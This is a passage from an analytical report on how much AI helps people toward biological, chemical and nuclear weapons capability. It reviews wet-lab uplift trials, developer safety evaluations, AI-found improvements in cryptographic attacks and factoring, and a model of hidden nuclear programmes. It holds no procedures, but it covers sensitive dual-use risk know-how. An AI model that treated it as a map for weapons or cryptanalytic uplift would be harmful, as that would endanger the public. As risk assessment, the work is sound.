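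The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The P value was 0.759, which means if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

The finer measures look better for AI. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences reached the conventional threshold of P below 0.05. The widest gap was 69 per cent against 55 (P = 0.059), and on that task the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates on the same task were 80 per cent and 62.5 (P = 0.025). That comparison is less trustworthy than the main one, because it leaves out people who dropped out after being randomly assigned to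 a group, and because enough comparisons will eventually produce a P value below 0.05 by chance.

Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones, so a lead gained near the start of a task carries through the rest. The 21 results are therefore much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be.

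Finally, the team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86 per cent. Because the team chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, it is only a weak test of whether AI has an effect, though the estimate is a reasonable guess at the effect's size.

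### What so few finishers do to the statistics

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues designed the trial to have 90 per cent power, but they expected many more people to finish than did. So did the biologists and experienced forecasters they surveyed.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
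|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted in the survey | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only nine people finished, and the main result depends on how they were split between the groups. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants can change the result of such a comparison. Two more finishers in the AI group would have raised its completion rate to 7.8 per cent and put it ahead.

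With five successes in the internet group, the trial's own test would have given a P value below 0.05 only if at least 13 of the 77 AI users (17 per cent) had finished, about 2.6 times the internet group's rate. AI could therefore have doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. Hong and colleagues put the trial's power, its chance of detecting an effect, at about 36 per cent if AI doubled the odds of success (successes divided by failures) and 73 per cent if it tripled them. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI having cut the success rate by three-quarters or having more than doubled it.

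The trial is still good evidence against the effect people expected. If AI had raised completion to the 27 per cent in the survey, about 21 AI users would have finished, but only four did. In a commentary published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's authors writes that the result surprised most specialists and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. That seems the right response, but it would be a mistake to conclude that AI gives beginners no help in the lab.

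The finishing rate is also a limited guide to what people could do outside the trial. Eight weeks is short, and participants who had got further with AI might have finished with a few more months, which a determined person would have. But participants didn't have to buy the materials or set up the laboratory, and they did the tasks separately, so they avoided the work of joining stages together, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses.

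The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped pay for the trial. It advised on parts of the design and had a representative on the advisory board, but had no authority over how the team ran the study. The advance registration and blind judging make it hard to see how a funder could have biased the main result.

### The Los Alamos pilot

Los Alamos National Laboratory had already run a similar but much smaller trial. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-day exercise with harmless bacteria for ten of the laboratory's employees who had never done this kind of work. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet. Each participant could make two attempts.

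Three of the five AI users completed all three days on their first attempt, compared with one of the five people without AI. After two attempts, four AI users and three of the others had done so. A chemical test then confirmed the intended product for three AI users and two of the others.

With groups this small, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least as large as three against one about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped anyone who was stuck, which probably narrowed the difference, since people without AI had more to gain from an expert's hint. Los Alamos National Laboratory's newsletter piece *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (July 2025) says the findings show ways AI can raise beginners' skills, but the scientific paper describes the results only as consistent with uplift.

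Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies of this kind should stop aiming for statistical significance. They think people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that a detailed record of where people went wrong is more useful than a single verdict. Their own preparatory sessions support the value of close observation. Volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button on machines that had none. The volunteers found these features distracting and went back to text.

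But someone who has to decide how dangerous a model is needs measurements as well as descriptions. Observers can record that an assistant confused people about a machine without knowing whether people using the assistant do better or worse overall. The Los Alamos team also recommends choosing a task that hardly anyone can complete without AI, so that any success with AI stands out. The Active Site trial came close to meeting that condition and shows the drawback. If the task is too hard even with AI, nearly everyone in both groups fails, and comparing them reveals little about whether AI helps.

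### Written problems

The results are very different for biology tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of hard problems of this kind. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy worked through written questions, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and some programming experience, mostly did one longer task each, with either AI or the internet alone. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

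The headline figure, that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is actually a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to a little over 17 per cent, or roughly three and a half times. This gain is large and much more certain than any result from the laboratory, but people with AI still got more than four problems in five wrong.

The beginners using AI still beat human experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The comparison somewhat favors the beginners, because they had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. On most sets, the best AI model alone did better than the beginners using AI. The beginners therefore did not make full use of what the models could do, even when the task was only to give the right answer.

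AI gave no advantage on one long design task, where the internet group averaged 58 per cent and the AI group 53 per cent. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key published paper for that task, and they suspect that this removed most of the benefit of using AI. If they are right, much of AI's value on other tasks came from finding and applying known information. The evidence is less clear, though, because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

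Refusals were rare overall. Nine in ten participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. The models were from the first half of 2025, and developers have since tightened their safeguards.

### Developers' trials

AI companies run their own studies before releasing a model, and the outcome they measure is usually a written plan. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven developers, listed only Anthropic as having run a trial on people, although OpenAI had published one on GPT-4 the year before. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days writing a plan for a dangerous biological project. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use a version of Anthropic's Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

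Later trials used trained biologists. Anthropic's 2025 system card (the safety report issued with a model) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a virology trial in which people with doctoral-level training did 1.97 times as well with the model as with the internet alone. A 2026 trial of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, involved 33 such biologists. Those with AI earned an average of 64 per cent of the available marks, and those without it earned 37 per cent. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders considered no plan fully workable.

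OpenAI's study of GPT-4 gave the same written exercise to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, which makes it the most useful study for comparing people with different levels of expertise. Access to the model raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, so the results are only weak evidence that experts benefit more.

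As measures of danger, all these trials share the weakness that a plan can look right to a grader and still fail at the bench for reasons that nobody wrote down. The companies also choose the tasks, set the thresholds and decide how much to publish about their own products. The main advantage of these trials is speed, because companies can test a model before its release, whereas four new frontier models appeared during the Active Site trial.

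### Why written tests and bench work disagree

By 2025, AI models outscored specialists on written tests of practical virology, and the gap has widened since. In April 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, found that pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on its written tests. Yet in the summer 2025 trial, access to models that could beat experts on written tests barely changed beginners' results in the laboratory.

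One explanation is that participants lacked tacit knowledge. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense if they needed to see someone doing the work. Professional scientists use AI heavily but also find it less helpful in the laboratory, according to a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

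Beginners may also be poor at using AI. Experts write the questions in a written test in precise technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Four in ten of the AI users in the trial never showed a model a photograph of their work. On the one task with enough successes to check, people who used AI more did no better than people who used it less. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users came to rate the models as less helpful, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

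Errors also affect results differently in the two kinds of test. A written test averages separate answers, so a model that is right nine times in ten scores 90 per cent. In the laboratory the chances of success at each step multiply, so ten independent steps with the same reliability have only about a 35 per cent chance of all succeeding. A beginner may also not notice a mistake in time to repeat the step.

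A further possibility is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the trial's conversations and notebooks. They looked closely at one task, which began with a choice that participants could make at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 AI users as having chosen correctly, of whom only 12 (21 per cent) completed the task. That made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and some then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had started the hands-on work with an approach that could have succeeded, which puts the success rate at 41 per cent (12 of 29).

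If all 60 AI users who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41 per cent rate, about 25 would have completed that task. That is a third of the AI group, compared with 18 per cent of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, bad advice could have hidden a sizeable benefit.

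The explanations lead to different forecasts. If hands-on skill is the obstacle, better models will help only a little until they can show people what to do or guide a machine. If wrong answers were the obstacle, the benefit may already be larger than it was in 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and answer badly written questions better. This is good evidence that the 2025 result is out of date for current models, but it doesn't show how much better beginners would now do, because the reanalysis included no new laboratory trials.

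Only a repeat of the trial could show that, and none with 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026. Active Site has said it intends to repeat the work. According to the METR commentary, the first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare and run. The commentary argues for a new trial every six months and describes good staff as scarcer than money. The cost is trivial compared with what developers spend on a model. The delay is the greater problem, because a trial that takes a year to organise will always test models that most users have stopped using by the time the results appear.

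### Beginners or trained people

Critics object that these trials study the wrong people. Beginners have so much to learn that even a large improvement leaves most of the work undone. Someone with a few years in a laboratory already has the manual skills, can spot a model's errors and knows what to ask next. If AI makes anyone dangerous, it will probably be such people first, so a trial of beginners would reveal the danger too late. No public laboratory trial has yet measured uplift for trained biologists, and the developers' studies of them cover only written work.

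Researchers usually give practical reasons for testing beginners rather than experts. Beginners are roughly interchangeable, so a random draw produces two similar groups, and anyone can check that a recruit has had less than two weeks' experience. Experts differ more from one another. A researcher three years past a doctorate and the head of a laboratory with twenty years' experience both count as experts, and if one group happens to get more of the veterans, any difference in results may be due more to their experience than to AI.

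A random draw still works with a mixed population, but it needs more people. To detect an average improvement δ in a score whose standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is σ, with 90 per cent power and the one-sided 5 per cent threshold that Active Site used, each group needs about

n ≈ 17 × (σ / δ)²

people. If AI raises scores by half a standard deviation, that is 68 in each group. If a wider mix of experience doubles the spread while the improvement stays the same, it is about 270. Few places could find 540 trained biologists willing to spend eight weeks on an experiment.

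Researchers could reduce that number by recruiting people with similar experience, such as those two to five years past their doctorate, or by testing everyone beforehand and comparing each person with their own starting level. They could also have each person do some tasks with AI and others without, as Zhang and colleagues did with their ten non-scientists, although people may carry over what they learned from AI into the tasks without it. A large effect shows up even in a small group, as it did with Anthropic's 33 biologists. The difficulty of comparing experts explains why the first trials used beginners, but it is a poor reason not to test trained people next.

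Trials with beginners are mainly useful for judging how many more lone actors could attempt something that specialists can already do. States and well-funded groups can hire trained people, so the results for trained people are relevant to them.

### Help with known methods

Every study described here scores people against something already known. Active Site's judges had fixed thresholds for success, Zhang and colleagues had an answer key, and the developers' graders had a list of what a good plan contains. A participant who invented a much better way to do the task would have earned the same score as one who followed a textbook, and might have earned a lower one if the marking scheme listed expected steps. The trials therefore measure coaching and access to information, and can't detect process innovation even if it occurs.

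The results also don't carry over to the discovery of new methods. A model that teaches beginners poorly could still help a team of specialists find one, since the specialists would supply the skills that the beginners lacked. Even a model that teaches established techniques very well might have nothing to add to them. The 5.2 per cent completion rate is therefore no reason to rule out AI-assisted discovery, and a much higher rate in a future trial would not prove that AI can help with it.

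In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, issued in September, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel ones. That judgement relies heavily on ratings by a small number of specialists, and Anthropic has published no outside assessment of it. When the company released the model's successor in November, it again kept strong biology safeguards on the version open to everyone (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

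A new way of making a known weapon does not fit neatly on either side of that line, because the weapon is old but developing the process would take much the same rare expertise as developing a new one. Someone who read only the two thresholds might overlook this case.

Tests of AI working alone provide some evidence on the skills needed to develop a process. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 real decisions from the records of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories, gave AI agents everything the scientists had known at the time and asked them what to do next. The best agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria. These were based on what each laboratory actually decided, so an agent with a different but equally good idea would have lost marks. The best agents interpreted earlier experiments well but seldom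 chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published that November, adds that many existing tests use images selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results. Developing a process consists largely of deciding what to try after an ambiguous result, so weakness at this would limit what an AI could develop without experienced people. But a hint from an experienced colleague may be enough, and a state programme would have such colleagues.

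The METR commentary calls for trials of expert teams working on new designs, and warns that they will be much harder to run. Researchers would have to recruit whole teams, define success for a problem nobody has solved and supervise work that might prove dangerous. Because discoveries are rare, the Active Site trial's statistical problem would also be worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 per cent of teams would find a substantially better process without AI and 6 per cent with it. A trial would need about 400 teams in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

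## Civilian cases where AI improved the method itself

By the end of 2026, AI systems had found better methods in mathematics, cryptography and laboratory biology, all in legitimate work. These cases are more direct evidence on process innovation than the trials with beginners, which scored people on methods that experts already knew. The most original results come from fields where researchers can check an idea on a computer. Where each test takes days, AI has produced narrower improvements. Where a test takes years, it is too early to judge AI's ideas.

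All these cases are successes that somebody, often the company that built the model, chose to publish. They show that AI can improve a method, but not how often such attempts fail.

### Ideas that need no experiment

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total length or cost, such as the layout that joins a group of towns with the least cable. For decades computer scientists wanted to know whether an algorithm that makes no random choices could find one in linear time, meaning that doubling the number of links would only about double the running time. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) showed that this is possible.

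In a passage that Aaronson (2026) quotes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, working "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They themselves verified the argument and then made it simpler and clearer. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, recalls that his wife had already spent about two years working on the problem.

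AI answered a famous question, but the practical gain for planning networks is negligible. The best earlier non-random algorithm took time proportional to the size of the network multiplied by a factor that stays at about 4 or below for any network of realistic size. An algorithm that uses random choices had reached linear time by 1995. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a non-random algorithm that they proved to be as fast as any that works by comparing costs, though they could not work out how fast that was. If the new algorithm also works only by comparing costs, theirs has run in linear time all along.

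Other researchers could use the result immediately. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), on the related problem of finding the shortest routes through a network, cited it before the end of the month. That paper includes proofs that a computer can check.

On the day that Khanna and colleagues posted their paper, Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, a central claim about which calculations are hard that had been open since the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof later that day. Aaronson's first impression was that the two proofs used similar techniques. Rivalry may explain the timing, since a company with a finished proof has good reason to publish when a competitor does. Still, this suggests that when one leading model can find a new method, others may soon be able to as well.

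### Cryptography, where safety depends on a difficulty

Public-key cryptography protects messages with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Nobody has proved that quick solutions don't exist, so someone might remove this bottleneck by finding a faster method. Cryptographers have long experience of testing such bottlenecks.

Lattice cryptography uses problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. The US government has chosen two lattice systems, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, as standards for protecting data against future quantum computers. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers with results it had obtained using unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm that attacks the kind of structured lattice used in both standards. The other three strengthen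 the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may give an attacker fewer openings.

Anthropic had shared drafts two weeks earlier with independent cryptographers and the American government. Several of those cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 specialists, which published its own verdict the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the time the attack needs, for a lattice with k components of size n, as roughly

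n^(p(k) × log n),

where p(k) is some polynomial in k. If k stays fixed, this grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential. To see the difference, ignore p(k) and take logarithms to base 2. The cost is then 2⁶⁴ steps at n = 256 and 2⁸¹ at n = 512, so doubling n makes the attack about 130,000 times as expensive. If the cost were 2ⁿ, doubling n would multiply it by 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. A designer who relied on larger n for safety would gain far less than expected.

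But the two standards keep n at 256 and increase k to become stronger, so the improvement does not apply to how they scale. CIRG calculated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations (a 302-digit number) to break even the smallest versions of the standards. Earlier attacks need much less computation but are still far from practical. Ryan (2026) agrees in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the findings do not break lattice cryptography.

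Anthropic's algorithm is therefore a new idea with no practical use yet. CIRG expects someone to improve it soon, but considers it an open question whether the improvements will make real systems any easier to break. Cryptographers have reason to be cautious, because attacks usually improve after their first version.

Anthropic also reported that its models found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Such failures are useful evidence about which bottlenecks are fragile, but only if outsiders know how hard the company tried. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they put into each. Few of the other cases here include that information.

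CIRG advises users not to depend on the difficulty of a single mathematical problem. It recommends combining systems that rely on different mathematics, making each one easy to replace, and standardising a wider range of designs even if some are less efficient.

An earlier project shows roughly what such a search costs. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a hidden symmetry in HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, which reduced its margin of safety. The model also found an attack on a shortened research version of the AES cipher that was 200 to 800 times faster, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). Willison (2026) reports that the model worked for 60 hours in total, at an estimated cost of $100,000, and that people intervened mainly to encourage it to keep going. Researchers then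 spent weeks validating the findings, longer than the model took to produce them. Anthropic consulted academics and sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, before making it public.

### Two factoring records without new mathematics

RSA, one of the most widely used encryption systems, depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number into the two primes that were multiplied to make it. Finding the primes can take months, but checking an answer takes one division. In 1991 the company behind RSA published a list of numbers and challenged people to factor them. The record for the largest number factored from the list stood at 829 bits from 2020, when a team factored RSA-250 using thousands of computers over several months.

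The record for factoring RSA numbers was broken twice in September 2026. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced on 3 September that he had factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) published the factors of an 896-bit number, having found them with Claude on 19 September.

Accounts of the first record disagree about whether Lu used AI. Hall wrote the next day, in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, that Lu had apparently used none, but noted a conflicting statement from the account of Devin, Cognition's AI agent. Lu had joked about using pencil and paper. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, by kjfriedo, credits graphics processors (GPUs) and AI agents, and later coverage also says that Lu used Devin. The second case is clearer because Weis himself says he used Claude. Ivezic (2026) adds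 in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that the work ran on idle GPUs.

The method was an old one. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the security of RSA, attributes the records to faster engineering, because the agents helped adapt existing software to run on GPUs. The software uses the general number field sieve, the best method known for ordinary computers. Its cost for a number N grows approximately as

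exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this formula, RSA-260 needs about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-250, close to the factor of three that Thomé, a member of the 2020 team, gave Hall. RSA-896 needs about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260. A 1024-bit number, which some old systems still use, would need about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, and a 2048-bit number, the usual minimum today, would need about 35 billion times as much as RSA-896.

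The record had stood for six years and then fell twice in 16 days, although the mathematics had not changed. Newer chips explain part of this, but cheap engineering labour from AI probably explains much of the rest. Many specialists knew how the method worked, but few had been willing to spend months rewriting software to beat a record. AI can therefore weaken a bottleneck by doing work that people already know how to do but have not thought worth their time.

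Better engineering of this kind matters most for obstacles that are already close to being overcome. Weis considers 1024-bit keys vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of GPUs, but no plausible improvement in software could make up a factor of 35 billion. That would take a better idea or a large quantum computer. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November 2026 the company's agents, working with cryptographers, did find two ways to make attacks on 1024-bit keys cheaper, though 2048-bit keys remain secure. RSA users can also restore the difficulty by choosing a longer key, an option that few physical processes offer.

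### Tests that take days or weeks

Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) notes that AI has made slower progress in biology than in mathematics because biologists have to test ideas in a laboratory. It describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, tested whether GPT-5 could improve a routine, harmless procedure for copying DNA.

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that scientists using GPT-5's changes to a lab procedure recovered 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of starting DNA as they did with a widely used commercial version. The instructions to the model were fixed, and nobody suggested ideas to it. In each of five rounds, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations, and scientists tested them and gave it the best results. Each round of experiments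 took one or two days.

The 79-fold gain comes from two improvements. The five rounds produced the most original idea, which on its own raised the yield 2.6-fold. In a separate single round, GPT-5 proposed 13 variations of a later step, and the best of these raised the yield 36-fold. That change was simple, and other researchers had reported a similar one. OpenAI does not expect the original idea to replace the standard procedure for most uses, because the standard one is simpler and more reliable. A process that is better on one measure may still be worse overall, and an AI system that optimizes for a single target will not account for other qualities unless someone adds them to the target.

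The screening tested each variation only once. When the team retested the eight best variations from the five rounds, many showed a smaller improvement than before. The final versions still showed an improvement in three independent repeats. This is good evidence that the gain was real in that laboratory, though OpenAI says the improvements are specific to its set-up.

The best of many noisy measurements is likely to be lower when retested. If the 44 variations in the five rounds were all equally good, and each measurement had a random error with standard deviation σ, the highest measurement would still exceed the true value by about 2.2σ on average. A model that produces ideas quickly therefore also produces more lucky results, and somebody has to repeat the experiments to identify them.

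Robots can take over some of that work. OpenAI's team had a robot test one of GPT-5's early variations against the baseline. The variation beat the baseline by a factor of 2.1 with the robot and 2.4 with human scientists, so the robot ranked the two procedures correctly. But it obtained only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as the scientists did, which OpenAI thinks may be partly due to subtle differences in how the cells were handled. A robot that works consistently may therefore be useful for comparing methods before it can carry them out well.

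In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a laboratory where machines run most of the experiments. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes the system's speed as unprecedented. The system tried more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells and cut the cost to about 40 per cent below the best earlier result.

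Staff still had to oversee the work, improve procedures and handle the ingredients, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*. A unit conversion error ruined one plate of experiments. The savings apply to only one protein and one production system. When the team tried twelve other proteins, a common test detected only six of them. Nobody yet knows whether the improved mixtures would work well with other proteins or production systems.

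The automated laboratory ran hundreds of times as many tests as the DNA experiment and reported a much smaller gain, but the two gains can't be compared directly because the projects measured different things and started from different baselines. OpenAI chose the DNA procedure partly because its simplicity left room for improvement, whereas the other project had to beat researchers who had already worked to reduce the same cost. The size of a gain therefore depends as much on how hard people had tried before as on the model's ability, so a large multiple over a convenient baseline is a poor guide to what AI would achieve on a process an industry has refined for decades.

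### Tests that take years

On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose of rentosertib, an AI-discovered drug for lung scarring, in a Phase 3 trial, the large study that regulators usually require before they approve a drug. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the company calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug discovered with generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

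Rentosertib is a new product rather than a process innovation, but it shows how long it can take to find out whether an idea works. AI may have helped find the compound faster, but it cannot speed up the lung scarring the drug is meant to treat, which worsens over months and years. The trial has to continue until doctors can tell whether patients who take the drug do better than those who don't. Some side effects appear only after many people have taken a drug for a long time.

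Slow tests also limit how much a model can learn. GPT-5 received results from five rounds of experiments in the DNA project. If each round had taken four years, five rounds would have taken 20, and developers would have replaced the model many times before the second result arrived.

### Where the constraint moves

When AI speeds up one part of a project, another part usually becomes the slowest. The table orders the cases by how long it takes to test an idea.

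| Case | Time to test an idea | Improvement | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanning tree | No experiment, only a proof to check | Linear time, with little practical effect | Verifying and simplifying the proof |
| Lattice attack | No experiment, since no existing machine could run it | A new theoretical attack, not yet practical | Judging the effect on systems in use |
| RSA records | Moments to check an answer, though finding it is a long computation | Two records in 16 days | Choosing the target and supplying the GPUs |
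| Copying DNA | One or two days a round | 79 times the baseline | Running and repeating the experiments |
| Automated laboratory | Many tests at once, run by machines | Cost about 40 per cent lower | Oversight and handling ingredients |
| Rentosertib | Three to four years to approval | Not yet known | Treating and following patients |

Software provides the best measurements of this effect because companies record each stage of the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Before a company can release a program, people still have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what goes wrong, and users have limited time for new programs.

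Some simple arithmetic shows how a large gain can turn into a small one. Suppose that coding makes up a share f of the work behind a release, and that AI makes coding s times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases then rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

A 180 per cent gain in coding makes s 2.8. For releases to rise by 30 per cent, coding's share of the work, f, has to be about 0.36. Even instantaneous coding would then raise releases by only 56 per cent, because the other 64 per cent of the work would remain. These figures are illustrative, since 180 per cent was the largest gain in coding and a smaller, more typical gain would imply a larger share. Some of the extra coding may also have produced code that no release needed.

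The same formula applies to research. In a laboratory that spends one day planning an experiment and two days running it, a model that plans instantly makes each cycle only 1.5 times as fast. If robots also halve the running time, the cycle takes one day instead of three. A large gain therefore requires both faster planning and faster testing, which makes the automated laboratory more important than its 40 per cent saving alone would make it.

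The arithmetic assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, but it may change. Computers can now check many proofs that once took experts months to review. CIRG used AI models to optimise Anthropic's attack and estimate its cost, so AI is already helping to assess its own results. Some constraints are harder to remove, such as the need to finance, build and license a plant after a process works. Laser enrichment also lacked a good enough market for many of its fifty-two years.

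### How far simulation could shorten physical tests

A good simulation lets researchers reject bad candidates without physically testing them. If one candidate in a thousand works and researchers can't tell which, they need a thousand physical tests, on average, to find one. Now suppose a simulation approves 90 per cent of the candidates that work and wrongly approves 1 per cent of those that don't. It approves about 11 of every thousand candidates, and researchers need an average of about 12 physical tests to find one that works. If the simulation wrongly approves 10 per cent, they need about 112. Even a mediocre simulation can eliminate most of the physical tests, but the number that remain depends heavily on how many bad candidates it approves.

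Running fewer tests does not always save time. A laboratory that can run 112 tests at once finishes as soon as one that runs 12, so automation can partly make up for a poor simulation. But neither automation nor a better simulation makes a single test shorter. In the DNA project, a perfect simulation could have replaced most of the five rounds, saving perhaps a week at one or two days a round, but scientists would still have had to carry out the winning procedure and repeat it.

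Simulation works best where researchers already have an accurate theory and enough computing power to apply it, which is also where Nielsen expects AI to do best. Biology is harder to simulate. OpenAI thinks some of GPT-5's variations performed inconsistently because they were sensitive to small differences in the state of the cells or the handling of the DNA. A simulation that left out these differences would have predicted more consistent results than the laboratory got. Including them would first require experiments to measure how much they matter.

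If a simulation overrates some candidates, an AI system searching it for the best result is most likely to rank those at the top, just as lucky measurements put some candidates at the top in the DNA screening. This problem can get worse as the system considers more candidates. Researchers can reduce it by testing a few candidates physically, correcting the simulation and searching again, so they need fewer rounds of physical testing but still need some.

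Durability tests are difficult for a similar reason. Engineers can test in months whether a part will last ten years by running it hotter or under greater stress. But this works only if they know how wear under those conditions relates to ordinary wear, and a part made from a new material or by a new process may wear out in a way that nobody has measured.

For drugs, simulation would probably help most in choosing better candidates for trials. If half of Phase 3 trials succeeded, a company would need two, on average, for each approved drug. If better predictions raised the success rate to 80 per cent, it would need 1.25. The company would save years of work on drugs that fail, but each trial would take as long as before.

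## Models and expert judgement on AI and proliferation

AI has improved many methods in civilian research, but no public record shows whether it has helped anyone obtain a weapon of mass destruction. Analysts therefore rely on formal models and on what specialists expect. They have used one detailed model to study whether new technology could let a state pursue nuclear weapons without other countries finding out.

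### A race between hiding and detection

The political scientists Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, divide the relevant technologies into two groups. AI, advanced manufacturing and simulation software help a state pursue a weapon in secret. Satellites, sensors and software that searches trade records help others detect the attempt. Each group gets a score, P(t) for hiding and D(t) for detection after t years, and the difference is the Relative Advantage Index:

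RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t).

Hiding starts at 20 and detection at 50, so the index starts at −30. There is no unit for measuring the ability to hide a nuclear programme, so Allison and Herzog used their judgement, choosing numbers that reflect a common view that detection is well ahead of hiding. They offer the model as an aid to thinking, not a forecast.

Hiding then improves along a smooth S-curve,

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt)),

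where g is the growth rate. The score can never pass 120, because even perfect design software would leave a state limited by physics and by how much material it could process. Detection improves in jumps, since governments have usually upgraded it after a crisis. The discovery of Iraq's programme, for example, led to the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. In the basic version of the model, detection gains 5 points after three years and 4 more after seven.

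The index determines the chance that others detect a secret programme:

0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI)).

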